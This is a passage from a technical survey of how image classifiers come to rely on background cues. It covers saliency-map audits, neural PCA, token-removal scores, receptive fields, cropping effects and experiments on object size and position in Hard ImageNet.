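A saliency map estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the prediction. The most common method, Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps near the end of the network and weights each one by how strongly it affects the score for the category. The result is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues measure how well the saliency map matches the object by calculating the IoU between the regions where the map exceeds 0.5 and the object mask. An IoU of 1 means that the two match exactly, and 0 means that they don't overlap.

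This overlap depends heavily on object size. Suppose the highlighted spot covers 2,000 pixels, is centred on the object and contains all of it. The IoU is 0.8 if the object has 1,600 pixels, but only 0.2 if it has 400.

Foreground focus, which Nauen and colleagues propose, corrects for size by dividing the object's share of the importance by its share of the area:

foreground focus = (importance of object / importance of whole picture) / (area of object / area of whole picture)

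Foreground focus is the object's share of the importance divided by its share of the picture's area, so it is 1 when importance is spread evenly. An object that covers 10% of the picture and gets 30% of the importance has a focus of 3. But correcting for area creates a different bias, in favour of small objects. An object that covers 5% of the picture and gets 25% of the importance has a focus of 5, even though three-quarters of the importance lies in the background. An object that fills half the picture can't exceed 2 even if it gets all the importance. Foreground focus is therefore suitable for comparing two classifiers on the same pictures, but not for comparing small objects with large ones.

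Both numbers assume that the map correctly shows what the classifier used, and there is good reason to doubt this. The average overlap between map and mask was similar across the RIVAL10 models, even though their RFS differed greatly. Kang and colleagues tested Grad-CAM more directly by masking the 20 patches it rated most important in pictures that a transformer had classified correctly. Confidence in the right answer fell by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.20 when they chose the patches by measuring the effect of removing each one. Foreground focus also depends on the method used to make the map. With Grad-CAM, the Swin family of transformers scored below 1, which would indicate a bias towards the background, but Nauen and colleagues suspect that a quirk of the software implementation caused the low score.

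*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) presents the most serious challenge to explanation methods. It tests whether explanations can reveal a spurious cue to someone who doesn't know what the cue is. The researchers planted known cues by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one category in the training pictures. To measure each network's reliance on a cue, they took pictures that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the affected category, then added the cue. The spurious score was how often the network switched to that category. They called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and category.

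Saliency maps could reveal reliance on a visible tag or stripe when the researchers knew the cue and looked at pictures containing it, but they were less effective for blur. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. On those pictures, the explanations from networks that relied on the cue and from normal networks were too similar to identify the faulty network conclusively. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting a planted cue in networks that did not rely on it.

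In the same study, 200 people decided whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw saliency maps, some saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores for how much the classifier relied on named concepts. A control group saw only predictions. None of the explanations was effective for people who had not been told about possible cues. For those who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible.

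Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network produced it. Guessing would be right half the time. Given saliency maps for simple drawn shapes, this classifier was 80% accurate when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. Even on pictures of the affected category without the cue, its accuracy was between 84% and 90%.

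This reply qualifies the earlier result but does not make saliency maps a good auditing tool. The separate classifier learned from dozens of networks that the researchers had deliberately corrupted with the cue in question. An auditor with one network and no suspect cue has no such training set. Saliency maps are better used to identify possible cues, which the auditor can then test by editing the picture.

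### Finding cues that nobody has listed

The tests so far can show that the background matters, but not whether the cue is the water, the swimmer's mask or a photographer's watermark. One way to find out is to look inside the network. ResNet-50, for example, represents each picture just before its last layer as 2,048 numbers, called neural features. The score for a category is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, so we can calculate which features contribute most to "snorkel" and look at the pictures and regions that activate them.

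Singla and Feizi used this approach to make Salient ImageNet. According to *Hard ImageNet*, people inspected the five features that contributed most to each category's score and marked each as core or spurious. Most were core. A later extension used the regions that activated core features as approximate object masks for nearly all of ImageNet. In 15 categories all five features were spurious, so there was no core feature to make a mask from. These became the categories of *Hard ImageNet*.

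Moayeri, Singla and Feizi also use the annotations to rank each category's training pictures by how strongly they activate the features marked as spurious. Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom makes the cue visible, and classifiers are less accurate on pictures without it. The photographs are unedited, so the drop can't be due to an editing artefact such as a grey patch. But pictures without the usual background may be harder for other reasons too, for instance because the object is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. The drop is therefore an association, and showing that the missing background causes it would require editing the background of the same pictures.

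A feature marked as spurious may not be strong enough to decide a classifier's answer. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) criticised the earlier work on this point in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, noting that adding noise to the regions it had labelled "core" and "spurious" made no significant difference to classification performance. They looked for harmful cues, which they define, much as *Spawrious* does, as cues that trigger the category when the object is absent, such as a bird feeder that a classifier labels "hummingbird".

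Their method, neural PCA, adapts principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary. For each training picture of a category, they multiply every neural feature by its weight for that category, which gives the feature's contribution to the score. They then find the combinations of contributions that vary most from one picture to another. The score becomes

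score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where αₗ(x) is the amount that component l adds to the score for picture x. A component often corresponds to a subset of the training pictures. For hummingbirds, one component picked out feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training photographs, while another 15% showed part of one.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers start from a plain grey picture and change its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make α as large as possible. If the resulting image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the component is suspect. For each category, they took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose images gave the highest confidence. A person then looked at each generated image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and heat maps for all of them. This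 took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, the researchers had 322 spurious features in 230 categories.

The researchers then searched for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas and jets of water as fireboats. Some photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the label was still "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet category. The researchers made these photographs into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on the cues.

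This method best answers the complaint that test pictures are unnatural, because the photographs are real and the object is absent. However, the researchers used the components to find the photographs, so the error rate on them doesn't measure the error rate on photographs of feeders in general.

Salient ImageNet and neural PCA both search for cues with adversarially trained networks, whose features are easier to interpret. With an ordinary network, the generated images would look like meaningless noise. But adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS in the RIVAL10 study, so they may depend on backgrounds more than the classifier being audited. The tests on other classifiers largely resolve this concern for the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found, but they don't cover cues that an ordinary network uses and an adversarially trained one ignores.

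### Removing one token at a time

Kang and colleagues avoid the substitute network by testing a vision transformer directly. Their transformers divide a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tokens. They remove one token, run the classifier again, and record how far its confidence in the correct category falls. This fall is the token's influence. After doing so for every token, they compare those outside the object's bounding box with those inside it, using two ratios:

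A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside the box

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

TSI stands for "token spuriosity index". A value above 1 means that, by that measure, the tokens outside the object have more influence than those inside it. Suppose the object covers four tokens with influences of 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, a watermark covers one of the other 192 tokens with an influence of 0.10, and the remaining tokens have no influence. M-TSI, which compares the largest influence outside the object with the largest inside, is 2, but A-TSI is only 0.03 because it uses averages, and the watermark's influence is averaged over all 192 background tokens. Kang and colleagues found watermarks in ImageNet this way, and they recommend M-TSI for most purposes.

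The three transformers tested had the same architecture but different training. On pictures that all three classified correctly, average M-TSI was 0.64 for ordinary supervised training, 0.68 for MAE (which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures) and 0.35 for DINO (which learns by matching the outputs of a second copy of the network). Ping-pong ball, hockey puck and space bar, whose objects are often tiny, were among the categories with the highest values.

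The two ratios, however, move in opposite directions as objects get larger. For the supervised transformer, M-TSI fell from 0.88 for objects of up to 40 tokens to 0.51 for those of 121 to 160, while A-TSI rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues conclude that M-TSI is better at detecting spurious correlations for small objects. But part of the fall in M-TSI would occur by chance. If influence were scattered at random, the most influential token would lie outside a 20-token object 90% of the time (176 of 196 tokens), but outside a 150-token object only 23% of the time. M-TSI would show that small objects increase reliance on the background only if it exceeded the level expected by chance for their size.

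Removing single tokens also misses cues that are spread out. If water fills half the picture, removing one patch changes little, because the other patches supply the same information. The method is therefore better at finding small cues, such as a watermark, than large ones, such as an ocean. Bounding boxes cause further errors. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background.

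Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their scores against known spurious cues. They compared the scores for 4,375 pictures with the results of a noise test similar to RFS. The two methods agreed for 60% to 80% of the pictures, depending on the transformer and the ratio, on whether the object or the background mattered more. They disagreed too often for either method to be reliable for a single picture.

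### Which tests to combine

A reasonable audit starts with a search that doesn't require a list of suspected cues. Neural PCA suits broad cues that recur in a category, and token removal suits small, local ones. Saliency maps and rankings can add candidates. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because every candidate still has to be tested by changing the image.

For each candidate cue, the most convincing test uses real photographs of the cue without the object. If the classifier still gives the label, unnatural editing can't explain the result. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues covers images that contain another object, by inserting the cue and counting how often the answer switches. Pasting objects onto both matching and conflicting backgrounds then measures how much accuracy the classifier loses when object and background conflict. Object ablation with several kinds of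 cover is a useful supplement, mainly when the classifier still gives the label under all of them. If a saliency map highlights the object but the answer changes with the background, the change in answer should carry more weight, because it is a measured effect on the classifier's output.

This combination deals well with the objection about strange pictures, but only partly with the one about unknown cues, because a person still has to recognise the cue in a generated image or a row of photographs. Feeders and graffiti are easy to recognise. But people could miss a slight background blur, which the explanation methods failed to reveal even when people knew to look for it. The problem would then first show up when the classifier failed on pictures from a different camera.

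## What happens to a small or off-centre object inside a classifier

Suppose a snorkel fills a 56-by-56-pixel square in a 224-by-224-pixel picture, and the rest is water. The snorkel covers 1/16 of the area, so an object that filled half the picture would have eight times as many pixels. The smaller object gives the classifier less detail to recognise it by and contributes less to the features the network averages near its final layer. If it lies near the edge, routine cropping may remove it before the picture reaches the network.

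### Three cells out of 49

ResNet-50 shrinks the picture in stages to a coarse grid. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate that neighbouring cells of the final grid are 32 pixels apart in the photograph, so a picture of this size has 49 cells (7 by 7). The snorkel is 56/32 = 1.75 cells wide, so its area equals about 3 cells (1.75² = 3.06). It rarely lines up with the grid, and overlaps between four and nine cells, some only partly. In a vision transformer, whose 196 patches are 16 pixels wide, the snorkel's area equals about 12 patches (3.5² = 12.25).

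Each of ResNet-50's 49 cells holds 2,048 features. Average pooling replaces the 49 values of each feature with their mean, and the last layer turns the 2,048 means into scores. Both steps are linear, so their order doesn't matter. As Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed, we can apply the last layer's weights to each cell first and combine the cells afterwards:

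score for "snorkel" = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₄₉) / 49 + constant

Here eᵢ is the evidence for "snorkel" in cell i, the weighted sum of that cell's features. Three snorkel cells with evidence of 10 each add 30/49 = 0.61 to the score. The other 46 cells can add as much with evidence of only 0.65 each. A snorkel cell therefore needs about 15 times the evidence of a water cell for the two regions to count equally.

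The earlier layers can produce large values for the object and values near zero elsewhere, so the water doesn't have to decide the answer, even though the formula is exact. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that scores small patches separately and averages the results. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right category was among its five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. In its heat maps, most of the evidence lay on the objects, and the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. For the tench, however, one of the strongest cues was the angler's fingers in front of a greenish background.

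To test how small an object can be before networks fail, researchers need backgrounds that give no clue to the answer. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to decide whether a picture of handwritten digits contained a 3. The 3 stayed about 28 pixels wide while the picture grew from 64 to 1,024 pixels across and the number of other digits rose from 2 to 400. The 3's share of the area therefore fell from 19.1% to 0.075% without any loss of detail. With about 11,000 training pictures, the best networks were reasonably accurate when the share was above 0.3%, and poor or no better than chance below that.

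The snorkel's share is 6.25%, far above that limit. In this range, average pooling did about as well as max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature. Max pooling was clearly better only for very small digits, and that advantage disappeared on microscope pictures of tissue. So dilution by averaging does not make a 56-pixel object undetectable to a network trained on enough objects of that size. But the number of training pictures needed rose rapidly as the digit's share of the picture fell. A network trained on few small snorkels may therefore not have learned to find them, though this is an inference from digits to photographs.

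### Each cell depends on more than its own square

Each cell can depend on more than its own 32-pixel square, which the count of three cells ignores. Convolutional layers combine each position with its neighbours, so the region of the photograph that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, grows over successive layers. For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture, so each of the 49 cells can depend on every pixel.

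Pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the output more than pixels near its edge. Suppose each layer applies a filter that adds up three neighbouring values in a single row of pixels. After two layers, the middle pixel reaches the output by three paths and the outermost pixel by one. After ten layers, the middle pixel has 8,953 paths and the outermost still has one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks that influence approaches a bell curve around the centre. The region with noticeable influence, called the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of the number of layers. In a ResNet they trained to label street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after.

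The snorkel affects cells outside its outline, which gives it more influence than three cells would suggest, but the water also affects the snorkel's own cells. If influence follows a bell curve that falls to about 5% of its peak at the edge of a circle 150 pixels across, a cell centred on the snorkel gets only about 40% of its total influence from the snorkel and 60% from the water. This estimate is rough because the 150-pixel figure comes from a different network. Even so, a heat map that highlights the snorkel's cells doesn't prove that the classifier used the snorkel, because the evidence in those cells may have come from the surrounding water.

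A smaller receptive field keeps the object and its background apart, and it can also improve accuracy. On the tissue images, Pawlowski and colleagues got their best results with receptive fields of 9 pixels. They suspect that the networks with larger fields picked up more spurious correlations. But on the digits, a 9-pixel field was too small to cover the shape of a 3, and did much worse than fields of 33 or 177 pixels.

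### How evidence from object and background adds up

Even a perfect learner would rely on the background for some pictures. To see which, suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that the learner has two cues, the bird's appearance O and the background B. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bird is a waterbird are

P(waterbird | O, B) / P(landbird | O, B) = P(O, B | waterbird) / P(O, B | landbird)

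because the two labels start out equally likely. Suppose also that, within each label, the background is unrelated to how the bird looks. Each probability on the right is then a product of one term for O and one for B. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = ln [P(O | waterbird) / P(O | landbird)] + ln [P(B | waterbird) / P(B | landbird)]

If a cue points to the right label with probability p, whether that label is "waterbird" or "landbird", its term has size ln(p / (1 − p)). The term is positive when the cue points to "waterbird" and negative when it points to "landbird". A background that is right 95% of the time therefore has a term of size ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The table shows what happens when the bird's appearance and such a background point to different labels.

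| Reliability of the bird's appearance | Its contribution | Total after subtracting 2.94 | Chance that the appearance is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | −1.56 | 17% |
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.75 | 32% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.65 | 84% |

When the bird and the background disagree, the learner should go by the bird if it can recognise it with 99% reliability, but by the background if it can recognise the bird with only 80% reliability. If every bird were that hard to see, the best rule on average would use only the background, with 95% accuracy overall and 0% on the minority groups. A rule that used only the bird would score 80% on every group, but ordinary training would still favour the background rule because it minimises the average penalty.

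A cue's reliability can vary between pictures, so the same learner can rely on the bird in one and the background in another. The threshold of 62 to 1 for waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set comes from the same calculation, but with unequal label frequencies. The land background adds −2.94 to the log-odds of "waterbird", the rarity of waterbirds adds −1.20, and an appearance that favours "waterbird" by 62 to 1 adds just enough to cancel both.

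A real photograph has more than one background cue, and the contributions of independent cues add up. If a second cue is right 90% of the time, the two together contribute 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14, more than the 4.60 from an object recognised with 99% reliability. But most background cues aren't independent. Waves, blue water and a wetsuit usually appear together, so an ideal learner would give them little more weight than a single cue. A learner that added their contributions as if they were independent would give the background too much weight.

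The result for the ideal learner is proved under stated assumptions. The claim that real networks behave similarly is partly an inference, though their design makes it plausible. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds it assigns to the two categories. With average pooling, this difference is a sum over cells. Brendel and Bethge tested how far ordinary networks add up evidence from separate regions of the photograph itself. They masked separated patches one at a time, then all at once, and compared the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, regions more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so simple addition describes them less accurately.

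Average pooling also weights evidence by area, which an ideal learner would not do. Suppose a network has learned from objects that fill half the frame, with total contributions of 4.60 from the object and 2.94 from the background. If the object shrinks to 1/16 of the frame and the evidence per cell stays the same, the object's contribution falls to an eighth of its earlier value, or 0.57. The background's contribution rises to 5.52 because it now fills 15/16 of the frame. When the two point to different labels, the background now far outweighs the object. An ideal learner would have left the background at 2.94, since a wide stretch of water is no stronger evidence about the bird than a narrow one.

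The calculation shows only how a network can give the background too much weight when objects are smaller than those it was trained on, even if its weighting was right for large ones. The two numbers are not a prediction for ResNet-50, because the evidence per cell changes when an object shrinks, and could even rise if a whole bird now fits into one cell.

### What cropping removes

The network usually doesn't receive the whole photograph. In the standard preparation of a test picture, as described in *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), software resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. A square photograph loses a strip 16 pixels wide from each side and keeps about 77% of its area. Most cameras produce oblong photographs, which lose more at the two ends.

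| Shape of photograph | Size after resizing | Area kept | Width cut from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 256 × 256 | 77% | 16 pixels |
| 4:3 | 341 × 256 | 57% | 59 pixels |
| 3:2 | 384 × 256 | 51% | 80 pixels |
| 16:9 | 455 × 256 | 43% | 116 pixels |

If a snorkel is 56 pixels wide after resizing and lies in the corner of a square photograph, the crop removes 16 pixels from two of its sides and leaves about half of its area. In a 4:3 photograph, the crop removes the same snorkel completely. The picture is still labelled "snorkel", so if the classifier answers "snorkel", the test counts the answer as correct, even though the classifier can only have based it on the surroundings.

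*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri et al.) compared the masks of objects in ImageNet images before and after the standard crop. In RIVAL10, where objects are mostly large and central, no object lost more than 25% of its area. In the 15 categories with strong spurious cues, many objects lost much more, and some vanished. Cropping normally increases a central object's share of the picture, but in these categories that share rose only slightly. Some of these objects, such as hockey pucks, are small. Skis have a shape that leaves a lot of background in any square crop, and snorkels and balance beams usually appear next to something much larger.

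During training, software instead cuts a random rectangle from the photograph on each pass through the data and stretches it to the standard size. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) gives the usual range for the rectangle's area as 8% to 100% of the photograph. The rectangle keeps the photograph's label whatever it contains. According to *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), only 23.5% of random crops overlap the object's bounding box with an IoU above 50%, and a crop often contains no labelled object.

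The figure of 23.5% exaggerates the problem, because IoU is also low when a crop lies entirely inside a large object. We can estimate how many crops miss the object entirely by assuming that the photograph and crops are square, and that all crop areas between 8% and 100% of the photograph and all positions are equally likely. About 31% of crops then miss a corner object a quarter as wide as the photograph. Fewer than 2% miss the same object when it is in the middle, and none miss a central square object that fills half the frame.

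A crop that shows only water but is labelled "snorkel" can teach the network only about water. In the two-feature example, the core feature would be zero for this crop, so it would add nothing to the core gradient but would still raise the spurious weight. Random cropping therefore probably strengthens the link between background and label, especially for categories whose objects are small and near the edge. Measurements show that crops lose the object, but how much this adds to a trained network's reliance on the background is an inference.

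Objects also tend to look larger in training than in testing, because a random training crop takes 54% of the area on average and the test crop 77%, and both end up 224 pixels wide. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* notes that this mismatch exists to some degree in most work on image recognition. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops scored 77.0% on test crops of that size, 78.4% on 288-pixel crops, which show each object with more pixels, and 76.6% on 448-pixel crops. The network did best when objects were roughly the size they had been in training, which is direct evidence that its features depend on object size.

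### Where ImageNet's objects are

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle and make it large. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, describe this tendency with two scores, which they calculate from the bounding boxes in ImageNet. The size score reflects the share of the picture that the object's box covers, and the centre score reflects how close the box lies to the middle of the picture. One simple way to put closeness on a scale from 0 to 1 is

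closeness = 1 − (distance from middle of box to middle of picture) / (distance from corner to middle of picture)

On this scale, a 56-pixel snorkel in the corner of a 224-pixel picture has a closeness of 0.25 and covers about 6% of the area. ImageNet's objects fill about half the frame on average and are rarely in corners. Bounding boxes overstate the size of thin objects. The box around a diagonal ski, for example, contains mostly snow.

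*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) gives a lower figure, based on a newer set of boxes. It cut 96,051 objects out of ImageNet pictures along their boxes, and the average box covered 33% of its picture. Much of the difference is probably because the newer set includes several objects in many pictures, and secondary objects are usually smaller than the main one. By either figure, a typical object has at least five times the area of the 56-pixel snorkel.

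Taesiri and colleagues also tested for centre bias by cropping each picture around nine points, at many levels of zoom. For each point, they counted the picture as correct if ResNet-50 classified any of the crops there correctly. On ImageNet, the central point reached 96.8% and the other eight between 94.5% and 95.9%. A wide crop around an off-centre point still includes much of the middle, so this small gap doesn't show that objects are spread evenly. The gaps were far larger in two collections meant to be harder. In ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, the central point reached 46% and the others 21% to 28%. In ObjectNet, a set of phone photographs of objects in unusual poses and places, the central point reached 69% and the others 47% to 63%. A good score on these collections may therefore partly reflect an ability to handle central objects.

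### Why position matters to a network

In principle, moving an object should not change a convolutional network's score, a property called translation invariance. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so moving the object moves its features by the same amount, which is called translation equivariance. Averaging over all the cells then discards the location. The last layer also gives all 49 cells the same weights, so any bias toward the centre must arise in the earlier layers.

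The border is one source of such a preference. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros, called padding. In an image where every pixel has the value 1, a filter that adds up a 3 by 3 block gives 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. The same patch of water therefore produces different features in different places, and later layers can use the difference to locate the border. Araujo and colleagues point out that the receptive fields of cells near the border include this padding.

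Pixels near the border also affect fewer cells. Under the bell curve used above, three-quarters of the curve for a pixel at the very corner lies outside the picture. In the corner, the 56-pixel snorkel would lose about a third of its influence on the pooled average. This estimate ignores any compensation the network may have learned.

ResNet-50's coarse final grid is another cause. Shifting the snorkel by exactly 32 pixels moves it by one cell, but shifting it by 10 pixels changes how it is divided among the cells. The network then computes somewhat different features, even when the snorkel is far from any border.

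The loss of accuracy on off-centre objects is well established for convolutional networks. In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, Szabo and Horvath (2021) found that accuracy drops significantly as an object approaches the image boundary. They attribute this to how the networks process borders, together with training data in which most objects are central. Altering the training images reduced the drop, so the data must be at least part of the cause.

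Vision transformers have a different weakness. Self-attention, the operation that combines a transformer's patches, ignores their order, so developers add a position code to each patch. In the standard design, the network learns these codes in training. Nauen and colleagues note that self-attention is not translation equivariant, so a transformer has to learn from data that a snorkel in the corner is the same thing as a snorkel in the middle. Unlike plain averaging, attention can give the snorkel's 12 patches more weight than the 184 patches of water. But the network has to learn which patches deserve more weight, and in ImageNet corner patches nearly always show background. A transformer may well learn to give corner patches little weight as evidence of an object, though this doesn't follow from the design alone.

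## Experiments that vary object size, position and background

Pooling, cropping and unfamiliar positions all weaken the evidence from a small or off-centre object. Only experiments can show how often this leads a trained classifier to rely on the background. One approach compares ordinary photographs of small and large objects. These pictures are realistic, but the objects, such as hockey pucks and trucks, differ in more than size. Another approach pastes the same object onto different backgrounds at different sizes and positions. Researchers can then control each factor, but the pictures look odd.

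### Fifteen categories with strong background cues

The categories of Hard ImageNet are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. Moayeri and colleagues chose them because all five features inspected for each category in Salient ImageNet were spurious. This was rare, as 4,370 of the 5,000 judgements in Salient ImageNet were "core" and only 342 of the 1,000 categories had any spurious feature. For "dog sled", two features responded to trees, two to dogs and one to dogs in snow, but none to the sled.

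Some of these judgements depend on what counts as the object. The features for "patio" responded to windows, a house, window jambs, furniture and patio chairs. The chairs are arguably part of the patio, whereas a puck is easier to separate from the ice.

Hard ImageNet has object masks for 19,097 training pictures and 750 validation pictures. The researchers compared it with validation pictures from the 20 ImageNet categories that make up RIVAL10. Those pictures mostly show large, central objects. The table shows results for four networks, none of which was used to choose Hard ImageNet's fifteen categories. Each cell gives the result for Hard ImageNet first and the RIVAL10 categories second.

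| Network | Accuracy, intact picture | Accuracy, object's box greyed | RFS | Overlap of saliency map and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 81% / 87% | 60% / 25% | −0.01 / 0.44 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
| ConViT | 80% / 86% | 60% / 25% | −0.12 / 0.31 | 0.22 / 0.36 |
| DenseNet-161 | 58% / 79% | 30% / 3% | −0.26 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | 72% / 77% | 41% / 3% | −0.53 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.30 |

Painting the object's bounding box grey left the networks with 52% to 75% of their accuracy on intact images for Hard ImageNet, but only 4% to 29% for the RIVAL10 categories. The networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories in both cases, so different odds of guessing correctly can't explain the gap. Their average confidence in the original label followed the same pattern, so the lack of a "none of these" option can't explain it either.

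Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) was negative for all four networks on Hard ImageNet, meaning that noise in the background hurt performance more than noise on the object. VGG-16 had the highest RFS on the RIVAL10 categories and the lowest on Hard ImageNet. A test on large objects may therefore be a poor guide to how a network treats small ones.

The researchers also refitted the last layers of two networks to choose among only the fifteen categories. ResNet-50 then labelled 94% of intact pictures correctly and still gave the original label to 69% of pictures with the box greyed out. For DeiT, a small vision transformer, the figures were 97% and 80%. Random guessing would score about 7%.

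However, object size directly affects all three measures, so some of the contrast with RIVAL10 would appear even if the networks treated both datasets the same way. Greying the box of a large object leaves little background for the network to use, and small objects tend to lower both RFS and the overlap with saliency maps. When Moayeri and colleagues gave object and background the same total noise, RFS was still lower on Hard ImageNet in most cases, but it was similar on the two datasets when the last layers were refitted and the noise was weak.

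In the ablation experiments on Hard ImageNet, two networks correctly labelled about 60% of images in which the object was hidden, so the background was often enough for a correct label.

### Small objects, or just strong cues?

Moayeri and colleagues averaged the object masks in each category and found that Hard ImageNet's objects are smaller and less central than RIVAL10's. They suggest that this leads networks to rely more on the background. The space bar, for example, is a plain strip near the edge of the picture, while the other keys cover more of the picture and have letters on them.

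Howler monkeys and baseball players are exceptions, because they are relatively large and central. The researchers conjecture that the backgrounds in these images are very easy to recognise. Howler monkeys usually appear in dense foliage, and baseball players stand on even green grass and brown dirt. The monkey pictures with the strongest spurious cues were all taken from below, with trees and sky behind the animal, so the viewpoint may be a cue too. Patios are a partial exception, since they are off-centre but fill much of the frame.

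These cases show that an object needn't be small for a network to rely on its background. RIVAL10 also provides weak evidence that small size can matter in an ordinary category. Its finches are smaller than its other objects, and an earlier study of the same pictures found that networks relied more on the background for birds. But fifteen categories selected for their strong cues can't show how closely object size and reliance on the background are related in general.

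Fatima and colleagues looked for that relationship across all of ImageNet. They removed the labelled objects from the validation photographs, filled the holes by inpainting, and measured how often ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, still gave the original label. They then compared each category's result with the average size and centrality of its objects. Balance beams had the lowest size score and volleyballs the lowest centre score, and both categories are in Hard ImageNet.

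Networks recognised the background more often in categories with smaller and less central objects, and the correlation was strongest when the researchers multiplied the two scores. But they describe it as "overall rather weak", and note that some categories are harder to classify than others even from the object itself. Part of the correlation may also come from the method, because removing a large object replaces much of the photograph with invented content and leaves less real background to recognise. The weak correlation therefore shows that size and position are poor predictors of which categories have strong background cues, but not how a network's answer changes when a particular object shrinks or moves.

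### The same object, shrunk and moved

Fatima and colleagues built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut each object out along its bounding box and inpainted the hole. They then resized the cut-out to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, which filled 6%, 14% or 25% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. They pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, on either the object's own inpainted background or one from a random photograph. The three sizes, two positions and two backgrounds give twelve combinations, each with 50 test pictures per category. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base.

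| Width of object | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

Replacing the background of a centred object lowered accuracy by 39 points at 56 pixels, 24 at 84 pixels and 12 at 112 pixels, so the effect was about three times as large for the smallest objects as for the largest. Shrinking a centred object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 20 points on its own background and by 47 on a random one.

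Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by less, between 3 and 10 points. Accuracy fell by the most points for 56-pixel objects on their own backgrounds, but it also started much higher there. As a share of starting accuracy, the drop was 16% on the object's own background and 26% on a random one.

In the other four networks, size had a similar effect, and a random background often had a larger one. All five scored between 80% and 86% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. For centred 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, ResNet-50 scored 12%, while CoAtNet, which combines convolutions with attention, and the transformers Hiera and MViTv2 each scored about 5%. ConvNeXt-Base's lead may come from its training. Fatima and colleagues credit its heavy use of altered training pictures, but it was also the only one of the five trained on a larger collection of images before ImageNet.

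The effect of position varied much more from one network to another. With 112-pixel objects on random backgrounds, moving the object to the corner barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy (55.9% against 55.6%), while Hiera and MViTv2 each lost about ten percentage points.

In the journal version of the paper, Fatima and colleagues conclude that most models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. The results strongly support this for size, but they show a smaller effect for position, which is nearly absent in some networks.

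### Backgrounds that suggest another label

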